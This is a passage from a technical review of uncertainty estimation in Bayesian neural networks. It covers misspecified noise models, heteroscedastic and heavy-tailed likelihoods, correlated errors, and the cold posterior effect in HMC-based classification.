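In the example, $V = 1/0.1^2 = 100$ and $J = 0.5^2/0.1^4 = 2{,}500$. The posterior variance is $0.01/100 = 0.0001$ and the sandwich variance is $0.25/100 = 0.0025$, so the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.05. Kleijn and van der Vaart use a similar example with an assumed variance of 1. Coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0% when the real variance is far above 1, and to 100% when it is far below.

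Neural networks do not meet the conditions of this theorem or of the standard version. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) describes coverage guarantees for Bayesian neural networks as "a longstanding open problem". For networks, the sandwich formula is therefore a guide to whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide, and by roughly how much, where the data constrain the function well. It is of little use in gaps in the data, where the prior sets the width.

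### A noise level fixed at the wrong value

In a flexible network, assuming $\sigma = 0.1$ where 0.5 is right gives each observation 25 times the weight it should have, so the posterior also favors functions that bend to follow the noise. Sampling takes more computation too, because the posterior narrows roughly in proportion to $\sigma$ in the directions that the data constrain, and the leapfrog steps must shrink to match. A path of the same length then takes about five times as many gradient evaluations.

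Bonneville and Earls (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery*, ran HMC with a fixed noise level that was wrong in two tests out of three. They simulated three physical systems, recorded each at 16 sensors to get 800 training points, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.01 or 0.05. The likelihood assumed 0.01 every time. With the noisiest data, the assumed noise was a fifth of the real noise, as in the 30% example. Their network had four hidden layers of 50 units, and they kept about 6,000 draws. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the average prediction against the true solution:

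| System | No noise | Noise 0.01 (as assumed) | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (shock waves) | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| Korteweg–De Vries equation (water waves) | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.172 |
| Heat equation | 0.059 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

An ordinary network had a smaller error than HMC in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the Burgers equation with the most noise, where the network followed the noisy points and HMC did not. Bonneville and Earls report these errors but not coverage, so the experiment doesn't show how far the intervals' coverage fell short. They also didn't run the sampler with the correct 0.05, so the effect of the wrong assumption can't be separated from that of noisier data. In two of the systems, the errors were oddly larger without any noise. Slightly overstating the noise should not double the error, and the chains may have differed in how well they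 explored the posterior.

Overstating the noise usually makes intervals too wide, but it can also reduce coverage because it gives the prior more weight. For example, a function value with a standard Gaussian prior might have a true value of 3 and be observed once, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. With the correct noise level, the 95% interval covers the truth 75% of the time, which is low because 3 is unlikely under the prior. If the analyst assumes a noise standard deviation of 2, the interval is twice as wide, but its center moves to a fifth of the observed value. It then typically extends 1.75 to either side of about 0.6, and coverage falls to practically zero.

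The standard remedy is to give $\sigma$ its own prior and sample it along with the weights. The quantity that HMC explores then becomes

$$U(w,\sigma) = n\log\sigma + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i;w)\big)^2 - \log p(w) - \log p(\sigma)$$

The $n \log\sigma$ term penalizes large values of $\sigma$ and the squared errors penalize small ones. For fixed weights and ignoring the prior, the two balance when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared residual. In the 30% example, 100 observations would determine $\sigma$ to within about 7%, and coverage would return to about 95%.

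Researchers use this remedy with HMC. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) applies NUTS to the joint posterior of weights and noise in models of materials and chemicals. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) does the same for three small UCI datasets, with a prior on the noise precision $1/\sigma^2$. That study also tuned a likelihood exponent for each dataset by maximizing the likelihood of validation data. The exponent can widen or narrow the posterior over the weights, so good scores there would not show that sampling the noise level was enough. Yao and colleagues did measure coverage, but they switched off the noise priors of the methods that had them.

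The prior on $\sigma$ can strongly affect coverage. Suppose an analyst who believes the data are precise uses a half-normal prior with scale 0.01, which puts nearly all its probability below 0.03. With 100 observations and real noise of 0.5, the most probable $\sigma$ is 0.21 and coverage is about 60%. With 10,000 observations, the most probable value rises to 0.46 and coverage to 93%. A flexible network also makes $\sigma$ hard to determine from a few data points, because a small $\sigma$ with a wiggly function can explain them about as well as a large $\sigma$ with a smooth one. The average over the posterior should include both explanations, provided the chain reaches both.

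Other remedies, such as bagging, leave the noise model alone and correct the width of the posterior. Bagging draws many bootstrap copies of the dataset, each with $n$ points sampled with replacement, computes a posterior for each copy, and averages the posteriors. The copies differ about as much as real datasets would, which adds the missing sandwich variance. In the 30% example, the bagged posterior has a variance of $0.0001 + 0.0025 = 0.0026$, and the interval for the constant covers 95% of the time. Coverage of new observations, however, rises only to 34%, because the noise band still has a standard deviation of 0.1. When the model is right, bagging makes the intervals too wide, since it doubles the variance and gives 99% coverage. It also takes a lot of computation, and most researchers cannot run fifty HMC fits of a network that takes days to sample. *Variational bagging* (2025) combines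 bagging with variational inference, which needs far less computation per copy than HMC.

### Noise that varies with the input

A single $\sigma$ cannot fit heteroscedastic noise at every input. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on half of the inputs and 1.0 on the other half. With plenty of data, the sampled $\sigma$ settles at the pooled value, $\sqrt{(0.04 + 1)/2} = 0.72$, and the 95% noise band is plus or minus 1.41 at every input. That is seven standard deviations on the low-noise half, so the band contains almost every observation there. On the high-noise half it covers 84%. Average coverage is 92%, which most researchers would accept as close to nominal, although the band is 3.6 times too wide on the low-noise half and clearly too narrow on the other.

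The location of the noise also affects uncertainty about the function. When a straight line is fitted to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the outer half of the range is noisy, the sandwich variance of the slope is 1.7 times the posterior variance, and the 95% interval contains the true slope 87% of the time. If the middle half is noisy instead, the pooled noise is the same, but the posterior variance is more than three times too large and coverage is above 99.9%. Wrongly assuming constant noise can also distort how the posterior weights different functions. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this for a linear regression in which the ordinary posterior gave too much weight to overly complex models.

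The obvious remedy is a network with a second output for the variance, an approach that David Nix and Andreas Weigend published in 1994. The loss for one observation, up to a constant, is then

$$\tfrac12 \log \sigma_w^2(x) + \frac{\big(y - f(x;w)\big)^2}{2\sigma_w^2(x)}$$

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary training with this loss can fail even on a sine curve with amplitude 0.4 and noise of 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still had not fitted part of the curve and assigned that part a large variance. A network trained on squared error fitted the whole curve in 100,000 updates.

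The cause is the gradient for the mean, which is the error divided by the predicted variance. At a point the network fits well, say with an error of 0.01 and a predicted variance of 0.0001, the gradient is 100. At a point it fits badly, with an error of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16, the gradient is 2.5. Training therefore concentrates on the points the network already fits well, and the imbalance grows. In the sine example, the effective probability of sampling a point from the badly fitted region fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

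Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, holding that factor constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend starting with 0.5. β-NLL cut the root-mean-square error from 0.019 to 0.006 on a task of predicting how an object slides, and from 2.25 to 1.12 on the UCI energy data, but raised it from 1.22 to 2.35 on the yacht data. Plain squared error, which predicts no variance, gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on all 12 UCI datasets.

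Seitzer and colleagues trained all these networks by optimization, and they attribute the problem to optimization. The true mean minimizes the expected loss, but gradient descent fails to reach it. Exact sampling would not have this problem, but HMC uses the same gradients, and a chain that starts from a badly trained network may take a long time to leave that region. β-NLL can't be used directly with HMC because its weighting changes the gradients without corresponding to any likelihood, so it doesn't define a posterior. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to a sampled version. It uses one network for the mean and another for the noise variance, and samples the mean network's weights with stochastic-gradient methods instead of HMC.

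### Heavy-tailed noise models

A less ambitious remedy is to keep one noise distribution for all inputs but give it heavier tails, usually by replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t. Averaging a Gaussian over an inverse-gamma distribution for its variance gives a Student's t, so this choice suits an analyst who knows that the noise level varies but not where. Outliers also have less influence on the fit. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and scale 1, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the prediction has magnitude 1 for a residual of 1 and 0.39 for a residual of 10, compared with 1 and 10 for a Gaussian with scale 1.

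Heavy tails cannot, however, make intervals wider where the noise is larger. In the example with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, the best constant-width band is plus or minus 1.64. It covers 95% of observations on average, but 100% in the low-noise half and 90% in the high-noise half.

The evidence mostly favors heavy-tailed likelihoods on predictive scores. In Seitzer and colleagues' comparison, a network with a Student's t likelihood was statistically tied with the best method on log-likelihood for 10 of the 12 UCI datasets, against 5 for β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$. On root-mean-square error, Student's t tied with the best method on 5 datasets and β-NLL on 7. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) tested Bayesian neural networks on data with Gaussian, gamma and Student's t noise, and recommends Student's t as the default when the shape of the noise is unknown. The Gaussian remains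 suitable for small samples with nearly Gaussian noise.

The same study found that under skewed noise the Student's t model shifts its central prediction, and it attributes the shift to the model accommodating the long tail. The gradients above suggest the opposite, that the t model gives the tail less weight and predicts closer to the bulk of the data, while the Gaussian follows the mean. Under either explanation, an analyst who needs the mean of a skewed quantity, such as a cost or a waiting time, would get a biased prediction from the t model, with intervals around the wrong center.

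### Estimating the variance after training

Networks that also predict the noise variance can fail in another way, which leads more directly to overconfidence. A network with enough weights can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The residuals are then zero, so the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found this collapse in modern networks trained with the usual loss. They report that the networks' uncertainty estimates on test data were extremely poor unless corrected using held-out data.

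Jordahn and colleagues did not see the problem that Seitzer and colleagues described. When they trained until the mean had converged, most existing methods predicted well. The predicted variances were far too small, but they were often larger where errors were larger, and multiplying them by a single factor fitted to held-out data corrected them. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation log-likelihood was best, which can be before the mean has converged. Early stopping cannot fully explain the difference, since the sine curve in Seitzer and colleagues' experiment was still unfitted after ten million updates. Network size may explain part of it. Seitzer and colleagues saw better fits with larger networks, and Jordahn and colleagues assume a network with enough weights to fit every training point.

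Jordahn and colleagues train a network on the mean alone, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit a linear predictor of the variance for each of its layers. The final prediction averages the resulting Gaussians. They use the intermediate layers because the last one may have discarded information that matters for the noise but not for the mean. On one target in QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best network trained jointly on the mean and variance, even though the jointly trained networks had also been rescaled on held-out data. The method still did better with only 200 held-out molecules. It also improved the scores of two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, for which joint retraining was infeasible. On the California Housing data, however, β-NLL did better.

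None of this work used HMC, and combining the fitted variance with a sampled posterior would need care, because that variance absorbs all of the frozen network's error, including the part due to uncertainty about the weights. Using it as the noise variance in HMC and then adding the epistemic term would count that part twice and make the intervals too wide. The estimate also depends on the quality of the held-out data and gives little information about inputs unlike them.

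The collapse itself should be much less of a threat to HMC. Settings of the weights that pass almost exactly through every noisy point have a very high likelihood, but they occupy a tiny volume of weight space. Averaging over the prior, the probability of the data given $\sigma$ is

$$p(y \mid \sigma) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, f,\, \sigma^2 I\big)\, p(f)\, df$$

where $f$ is the vector of function values at the training inputs. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, this tends to the prior density of a function that passes through all the points. If that density is finite, there is no unlimited reward for a vanishing variance. The argument holds for the full posterior and not for a short run, so a chain that starts at a network whose variance has already collapsed may stay near it.

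Rescaling after training can also correct intervals that are too wide. *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (2026) combines a learned variance with the measurement covariance of a supernova catalogue, and estimates epistemic uncertainty by dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. A single scaling factor, fitted on separate calibration data, reduced the miscalibration area (the gap between stated and measured coverage, added up over all levels) from 0.09 to 0.02. It also cut the average predictive variance from 0.264 to 0.126, so the original intervals were mostly too wide. A single factor cannot correct coverage that is uneven across inputs. The simplest form of conformal prediction, which sets interval widths directly from held-out errors, has the same weakness.

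### Correlated errors

The sum of squared errors in $U(w)$ is based on the assumption that errors are independent, but measurements from the same instrument, patient or neighborhood often have correlated errors. Suppose 100 observations of a constant come in 10 groups of 10, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the sample mean is then $1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times what it would be with independent errors, so the 100 points are only as informative as about 18 independent ones. Even if the analyst knows the noise level exactly, a 95% interval that ignores the correlation covers the constant only about 60% of the time.

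Unlike in the 30% example, intervals for new observations still cover 94%, because most of the variance in new observations is noise and the analyst has the size of that noise right. A researcher who checks coverage on noisy held-out data would see almost nothing wrong, even though the interval for the underlying function is less than half as wide as it should be.

A neural network can do worse if its inputs identify the group, as a sensor's location does, because it can fit each group's shared error as if it were part of the function. Only the other half of the variance then looks like noise, so the estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.71 of the real value. Held-out points from the same groups share the same errors, so the fit looks good under a random split into training and test data. A 95% noise band would cover only 83% of observations from a new group. Splitting the data by group would expose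 the problem.

The sandwich formula extends to this case if $J$ is the variance of the summed gradient divided by the number of observations, so that it includes the correlations. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) proves such a result for hierarchical models, which describe grouped data, and notes that the intervals can be too narrow or too wide. For ordinary linear regression, *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) calls standard errors that are too small the more dangerous consequence of correlated errors. The estimates stay unbiased, but effects look more significant than they are.

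The remedy is to put the correlations into the likelihood. With a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the errors, the data term becomes

$$\tfrac12\big(y - f(w)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(y - f(w)\big)$$

*Neural networks for geospatial data* (2023) trains networks by optimization rather than HMC, using a loss of this form with a Gaussian process to describe how the errors correlate across space. One of the main difficulties is that the loss no longer splits into separate terms for small batches of data. This would matter less for HMC, which uses all the data at every step anyway, although a general $\Sigma$ still has $n^2$ entries. For grouped data, $\Sigma$ splits into small blocks and adds little computation. Choosing $\Sigma$ is the harder problem, because a slowly varying error and a slowly varying function look the same in the data, and only the analyst's assumptions can separate them.

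### Almost no noise, and a model that cannot fit

Many networks learn to imitate a computer simulation that is too slow to run often. The simulation always returns the same output for the same input, so there is almost no noise, and the analyst can usually generate a lot of data. The errors arise because the network is not flexible enough to match the simulation everywhere. The usual split of variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts has no term for such errors.

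Suppose the simulation computes $x^2$ for inputs between −1 and 1 and the model is a constant, for which the best value is 1/3. With an assumed noise of 0.01, the posterior standard deviation of the constant is 0.001 with 100 points and 0.0001 with 10,000. The error at $x = 0$ is about 0.33 however many points there are, and the 95% predictive intervals contain the simulation's output for only about 3% of inputs. Bagging would not help, because the sandwich variance also shrinks as $1/n$. It describes uncertainty about the best constant, which itself differs from the simulation's output at almost every input.

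Sampling $\sigma$ raises average coverage to 96%, with $\sigma$ settling at 0.30, the root-mean-square error of the best constant. But the misses always occur in the outer 4% of the input range, and repeating the simulation there would give the same miss each time. Treating the error as independent noise also gives wrong uncertainties for quantities that combine several predictions. For example, the energy needed to form a defect in a crystal is the difference between the energies of two very similar structures, whose errors largely cancel.

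Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, analyze this situation for models of atomic energies trained on quantum-chemical calculations. They show that when there are many more data points than parameters, the ordinary posterior shrinks to a point and its average log score gets worse in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise. In the $x^2$ example, the penalty is 444 natural-log units per observation at a noise of 0.01 and 100 times that at 0.001.

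Their remedy starts from the observation that for each training point there are usually some parameter settings that reproduce it exactly, even though no single setting reproduces them all. To avoid the growing penalty, a distribution over parameters must give some probability to a setting of this kind for every training point. For each point $i$, they therefore look for the setting that fits it exactly and fits the rest of the data as well as possible. For a linear model, which multiplies a vector of features $F_i$ by the parameters, the answer is a simple correction to the ordinary fit $\theta^*$:

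$$\theta_i = \theta^* + \frac{y_i - \theta^* \cdot F_i}{h_i}\, A F_i, \qquad h_i = F_i^{\top} A F_i$$

Here $A$ is the inverse of the average of $F_i F_i^{\top}$, with a small contribution from the prior, and $h_i$ measures how unusual point $i$ is. The method then draws parameters uniformly from the smallest box, suitably rotated, that contains all the $\theta_i$. In the $x^2$ example, each $\theta_i$ is the output at point $i$, so the box runs from 0 to 1 and contains every output.

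One test of the method used a model of tungsten with 1,596 parameters, trained on up to about 130,000 energies and forces, with 10,000 held out. The share of held-out values outside the range of predictions fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training data grew. The average error implied by the sampled parameters was only 23% larger than the measured one, so the low miss rate was not merely the result of an overly wide range. The analysis took about 20 minutes on one processor core. On an alloy of four metals, the method slightly underestimated the largest errors.

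These are linear models fitted without HMC, and the correction formula does not apply to a network's weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) takes a first step toward neural networks by adding a linear correction to a trained network and applying the method only to that correction. The method also requires data that are nearly free of noise. With noisy observations, a parameter setting that reproduces a point exactly also reproduces its noise, so the intervals would be too wide for the underlying function.

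## Class labels, and why the sampled posterior can be too unsure

In regression, an analyst who knows the measurements are precise can choose a small $\sigma$. The usual classification likelihood has no such setting because it contains only the network's class probabilities, so the weights alone determine how much label noise the model allows. If the weights give "cat" a probability of 0.7 for some photograph, then under that model 30% of the labels for such photographs would be something else.

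*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a two-class dataset in which a couple of points lie on the wrong side of an otherwise simple boundary. Ignoring those points is reasonable if some labels are wrong, but the boundary should bend around them if every label is right. Analysts would normally use the same network, prior and likelihood in both cases, so the model must fit badly in at least one.

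### How a softmax model overestimates label noise

A simplified calculation by Kapoor and colleagues shows how unsure the posterior can be. Suppose the prior makes every set of class probabilities for an image equally likely. This prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probabilities that add up to one, with all its parameters equal to 1. Observing the image's label raises the parameter for that class to 2. With $C$ classes, the average posterior probability of the observed label is then $2/(C+1)$. For 100 classes that is about 2%, even though the image is in the training set.

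In a real network, similar images inform one another. Suppose the network treats $n$ photographs with the same label as interchangeable. The average probability of that label becomes

$$\frac{1+n}{C+n}$$

With ten classes and 100 photographs, the model's confidence is 101/110, or 92%. If the labels contain no errors, it should be close to 100%, so the model is underconfident.

A real network's prior is not uniform over class probabilities, and the network's confidence can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Still, Izmailov and colleagues found underconfidence when they ran HMC on CIFAR-10, where very few labels are wrong.

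### Cooling the posterior

A common remedy is to sharpen the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1, which gives a cold posterior:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T} = \exp\big(-U(w)/T\big)$$

Setting $T = 0.1$ counts every observation ten times. It also raises the prior to the tenth power, which cuts the variance of a Gaussian prior to a tenth. Some researchers apply the power only to the likelihood, and with Gaussian priors the two versions differ only in the prior variance. In the example with 100 photographs, $T = 0.1$ raises the probability from 92% to 1,001/1,010, or 99%. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at its highest points, and sampling it becomes similar to training a deep ensemble (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024, *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*).

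In regression, cooling the likelihood only rescales the noise variance. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, raised to the power $1/T$, is proportional to a Gaussian with variance $T\sigma^2$, so setting $T = 0.25$ has the same effect on the weights as halving $\sigma$. Classification has no $\sigma$, but the temperature can play the same role.

A cooled softmax likelihood is harder to interpret. At $T = 0.1$, cooling raises each class probability to the tenth power. For two classes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these powers add up to 0.11 instead of 1, so they are not probabilities of the two labels. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the cooled likelihood is correct for an analyst who saw the same label $1/T$ times. This interpretation is mathematically coherent, but it leaves open whether counting each label ten times is justified.

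### The dispute over T = 1

If the prior and likelihood are right, sampling at $T = 1$ should predict at least as well on average as sampling at any other temperature. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found otherwise for two networks, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. For both, sampling at $T = 1$ gave worse predictions than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the sampled networks together predicted better than a single trained one. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

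Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect. They also showed that researchers had been cooling their posteriors for years without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake.

They then looked for the cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. Their sampler used small batches and had no acceptance test, so they compared it with HMC on networks of one to three layers with ten units each. The data came from the model's own prior and likelihood, so in theory $T = 1$ should work best. It did for both samplers, which suggested that the sampler was not the cause. An experiment with a cleaner likelihood was inconclusive, and they mainly suspected the prior.

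In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues repeated the film-review test with HMC, running one chain of 40 draws at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T = 1$. Lower temperatures improved only the calibration error, and only slightly. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, compared with the published 81%, so that part of the original finding partly failed to replicate.

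The CIFAR-10 result did replicate, and Izmailov and colleagues traced it to data augmentation. They used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler again and switched augmentation on and off in networks with two kinds of normalization layer. These layers rescale the signals inside a network. Batch normalization uses statistics of the whole batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The second kind, filter response normalization, avoids this dependence.

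| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy at T = 1 | Cross-entropy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cross-entropy is the negative average log-likelihood, so lower is better. Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalization the network used. The most accurate combination in the table was the cooled one with augmentation, so practitioners still had a reason to cool.

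The table comes from single chains at two temperatures. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the photographs only at temperature 1, so it is unknown whether mild cooling, say to $T = 0.5$, would have removed the underconfidence they found there.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, agreed that augmentation is enough to cause the effect, but showed that it is not necessary by producing the effect without it, using small random subsets of the data for training. They expect no single cause and no simple fix. As evidence that a poor sampler is not necessary either, they cite Adlam and colleagues (2020), who found that cooling also helped in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model overestimated the noise. For example, if the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model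 assumes 0.2, then $T = 0.25$ restores the correct weight of the data.

### Augmentation makes each image count for less

With augmentation, the sampler uses a randomly altered copy of a training image each time it needs that image. Kapoor and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the HMC study, derived what this does to the posterior. Suppose image $x_i$ has $K$ possible copies $t_1(x_i), \dots, t_K(x_i)$. At each step the sampler computes the gradient of the log-likelihood for one copy chosen at random. The average of that gradient over the random choice is

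$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla \log p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big) = \nabla \log \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big)^{1/K}$$

In the limit of small steps and long runs, the draws therefore come from

$$p_{\text{aug}}(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big)^{1/K}$$

This posterior for the enlarged dataset gives each copy $1/K$ of its normal weight, which is the same as using a likelihood at temperature $K$.

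The amount of evidence lost depends on how different the copies are. If all $K$ copies are practically identical, their likelihoods, each raised to the power $1/K$, multiply to that of one full observation. If the network's outputs on the copies are unrelated, the original image counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. In the example with 100 photographs, four unrelated copies of each would leave 25 effective observations of the original images and lower the model's confidence from 92% to 26/35, or 74%.

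Kapoor and colleagues confirmed the prediction with HMC on 50 points from part of a two-spiral pattern. Samples from the flip-augmented posterior fit the training points worse than samples from the ordinary one, and $T = 0.1$ gave a nearly perfect fit. On CIFAR-10 they used a small-batch sampler and varied the augmentation. For horizontal or vertical flips, which make two versions of each image, $T = 1$ gave the best test log-likelihood. The best temperature was between 0.01 and 0.1 for random crops, which make about 100 versions, and 0.0001 or lower for AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion.

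Setting $T = 1/K$ would restore full weight to every copy, but this can overcorrect. If the copies are identical, it counts one label $K$ times. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, add that a photograph can be rotated by infinitely many angles, so full weight for every copy would make the prior irrelevant. A person labeled the photograph only once, so its copies are not independent evidence. Together, the copies should count as somewhere between one and $K$ observations, depending on how much information they add.

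*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that data augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect when the augmented data carry more information about the process that generated the data, and so make the training loss track the expected loss more closely.

Nabarro and colleagues tried to treat augmentation properly by putting it into the model. Their likelihood averages the network's class probabilities over the copies before taking the logarithm:

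$$\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathrm{softmax}_{y_i}\, f\big(t_j(x_i); w\big)$$

The usual procedure averages the logarithms instead. If a two-class network gives two copies "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "not cat", which add up to 0.89. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.7 and 0.3. Nabarro and colleagues also tested a version that averages the network's raw outputs. With a small fixed set of copies, they could compute both likelihoods exactly.

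The cold posterior effect persisted in these models, so an invalid likelihood cannot be the whole explanation. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood may still describe the data badly, since the people who labeled the photographs did not look at every flipped and cropped version. Both points are compatible with the basic problem, which is that averaging over copies makes the probabilities add up to one but does not let the analyst specify that the labels are nearly free of errors.

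### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, gives a reason why counting a label several times might be correct. Benchmark datasets leave out ambiguous images. The assistants who collected CIFAR-10 had instructions to exclude doubtful cases, and the creators of ImageNet required several people to agree. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same label. The probability of that outcome is

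$$P(\text{all choose } y \mid x, w) = P(\text{one person chooses } y \mid x, w)^S$$

If seven labelers must agree and each is right with probability 0.8, the likelihood is $0.8^7 = 0.21$, which is a cold likelihood with $T = 1/7$. It separates good weights from mediocre ones more sharply than a single label does. With one labeler, weights that give the label a probability of 0.95 have 1.2 times the likelihood of weights that give it 0.8. The ratio rises to 3.3 when seven labelers agree.

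The theory affects prediction as well. If the test images went through the same filter, the probability of a label given that seven people agreed is

$$\frac{0.8^7}{0.8^7 + 0.2^7} = 0.9999$$

for two classes. A network that correctly reports 0.8 for a single labeler would therefore look badly underconfident on a filtered test set, although it would be calibrated on unfiltered images labeled by one person.

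The match between $T$ and $1/S$ is approximate. A complete model would include the images that the labelers rejected, because disagreement shows that an image lies near a class boundary. Standard practice ignores those images, which are usually lost. In Aitchison's simulations, the best temperature fell as $S$ rose but did not equal $1/S$ exactly.

Aitchison tested the theory on galaxy images from the Galaxy Zoo 2 project, where about 50 volunteers had classified each image. One dataset held 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other held the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. Adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels made cooling less helpful and, with enough errors, harmful.

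In another test, Aitchison trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Cooling helped a lot with the single original labels but very little with all 50. This is weaker evidence that filtering caused the original problem than it seems, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger either way. Aitchison acknowledges this but argues that a Bayesian analysis should use all the labels anyway.

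Other results are evidence against filtering as the main cause. Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect in a real filtered dataset, though they could produce one by simulating strong filtering. The theory also predicts the same best temperature for any random subset of the data, but in their experiments the effect grew as the training set shrank. The effect also disappeared in the CIFAR-10 experiment without augmentation, even though turning augmentation off doesn't make the dataset less filtered. Filtering probably worsens existing underconfidence without being enough to cause it in every network.

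Sommer and Rügamer now attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of classification likelihood rather than to a flawed posterior. The likelihood helps define the posterior, so these explanations are less distinct than they sound.

### Replacing the temperature with a prior

Some researchers prefer to keep the likelihood unchanged and express the belief that labels are clean through the prior. A more confident Gaussian prior on the weights does not achieve this. Marek and colleagues varied the prior's scale for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The predictions of networks drawn from the prior ranged from nearly uniform to very confident, but the posterior at $T = 1$ had low confidence at every scale. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior had confidence near 10%, the minimum for ten classes.

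Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed a prior on the predictions at the training inputs. It is a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to a small number $\alpha$:

$$p(\hat y) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{C} \hat y_k^{\,\alpha - 1}$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the prior density is high wherever some class has a predicted probability near zero. The prior does not depend on the labels. In the uniform calculation with 100 classes, $\alpha = 0.01$ raises the average confidence in the observed label from 2% to 50.5%, exactly as $T = 0.01$ does.

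However, this prior does not define a valid distribution when used directly on the weights. With two classes and a gap $g$ between the network's two outputs, the smaller probability is about $e^{-g}$, so the density is about $e^{(1-\alpha)g}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the density is about 8,000 at a gap of 10 and 66 million at a gap of 20, and it keeps growing as the gap widens.

This growth is harmless in a distribution over probabilities, because it happens in an ever smaller part of the range between 0 and 1. Changing variables from the probability to the gap would contribute a factor of about $e^{-g}$, which more than cancels the growth. Applying the density directly to the weights omits that factor. Because the weights can grow without limit, the total probability is then infinite and the posterior is also invalid. Adding a Gaussian prior on the weights does not always fix this. In a plain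 three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by eight, so the Dirichlet term grows faster than the Gaussian penalty and HMC would have no proper distribution to sample.

Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the Dirichlet distribution with Gaussians on the network's outputs, which turns classification into a kind of regression. On CIFAR-10 with a small-batch sampler, this model performed nearly its best at $T = 1$, while the softmax likelihood needed $T = 0.001$. Marek and colleagues later showed that the substitution changes the likelihood as well as the prior, and that neither change alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior.

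Their own version, called DirClip, keeps the Dirichlet form but stops rewarding a class probability once its logarithm falls below a limit $v$, for example −10:

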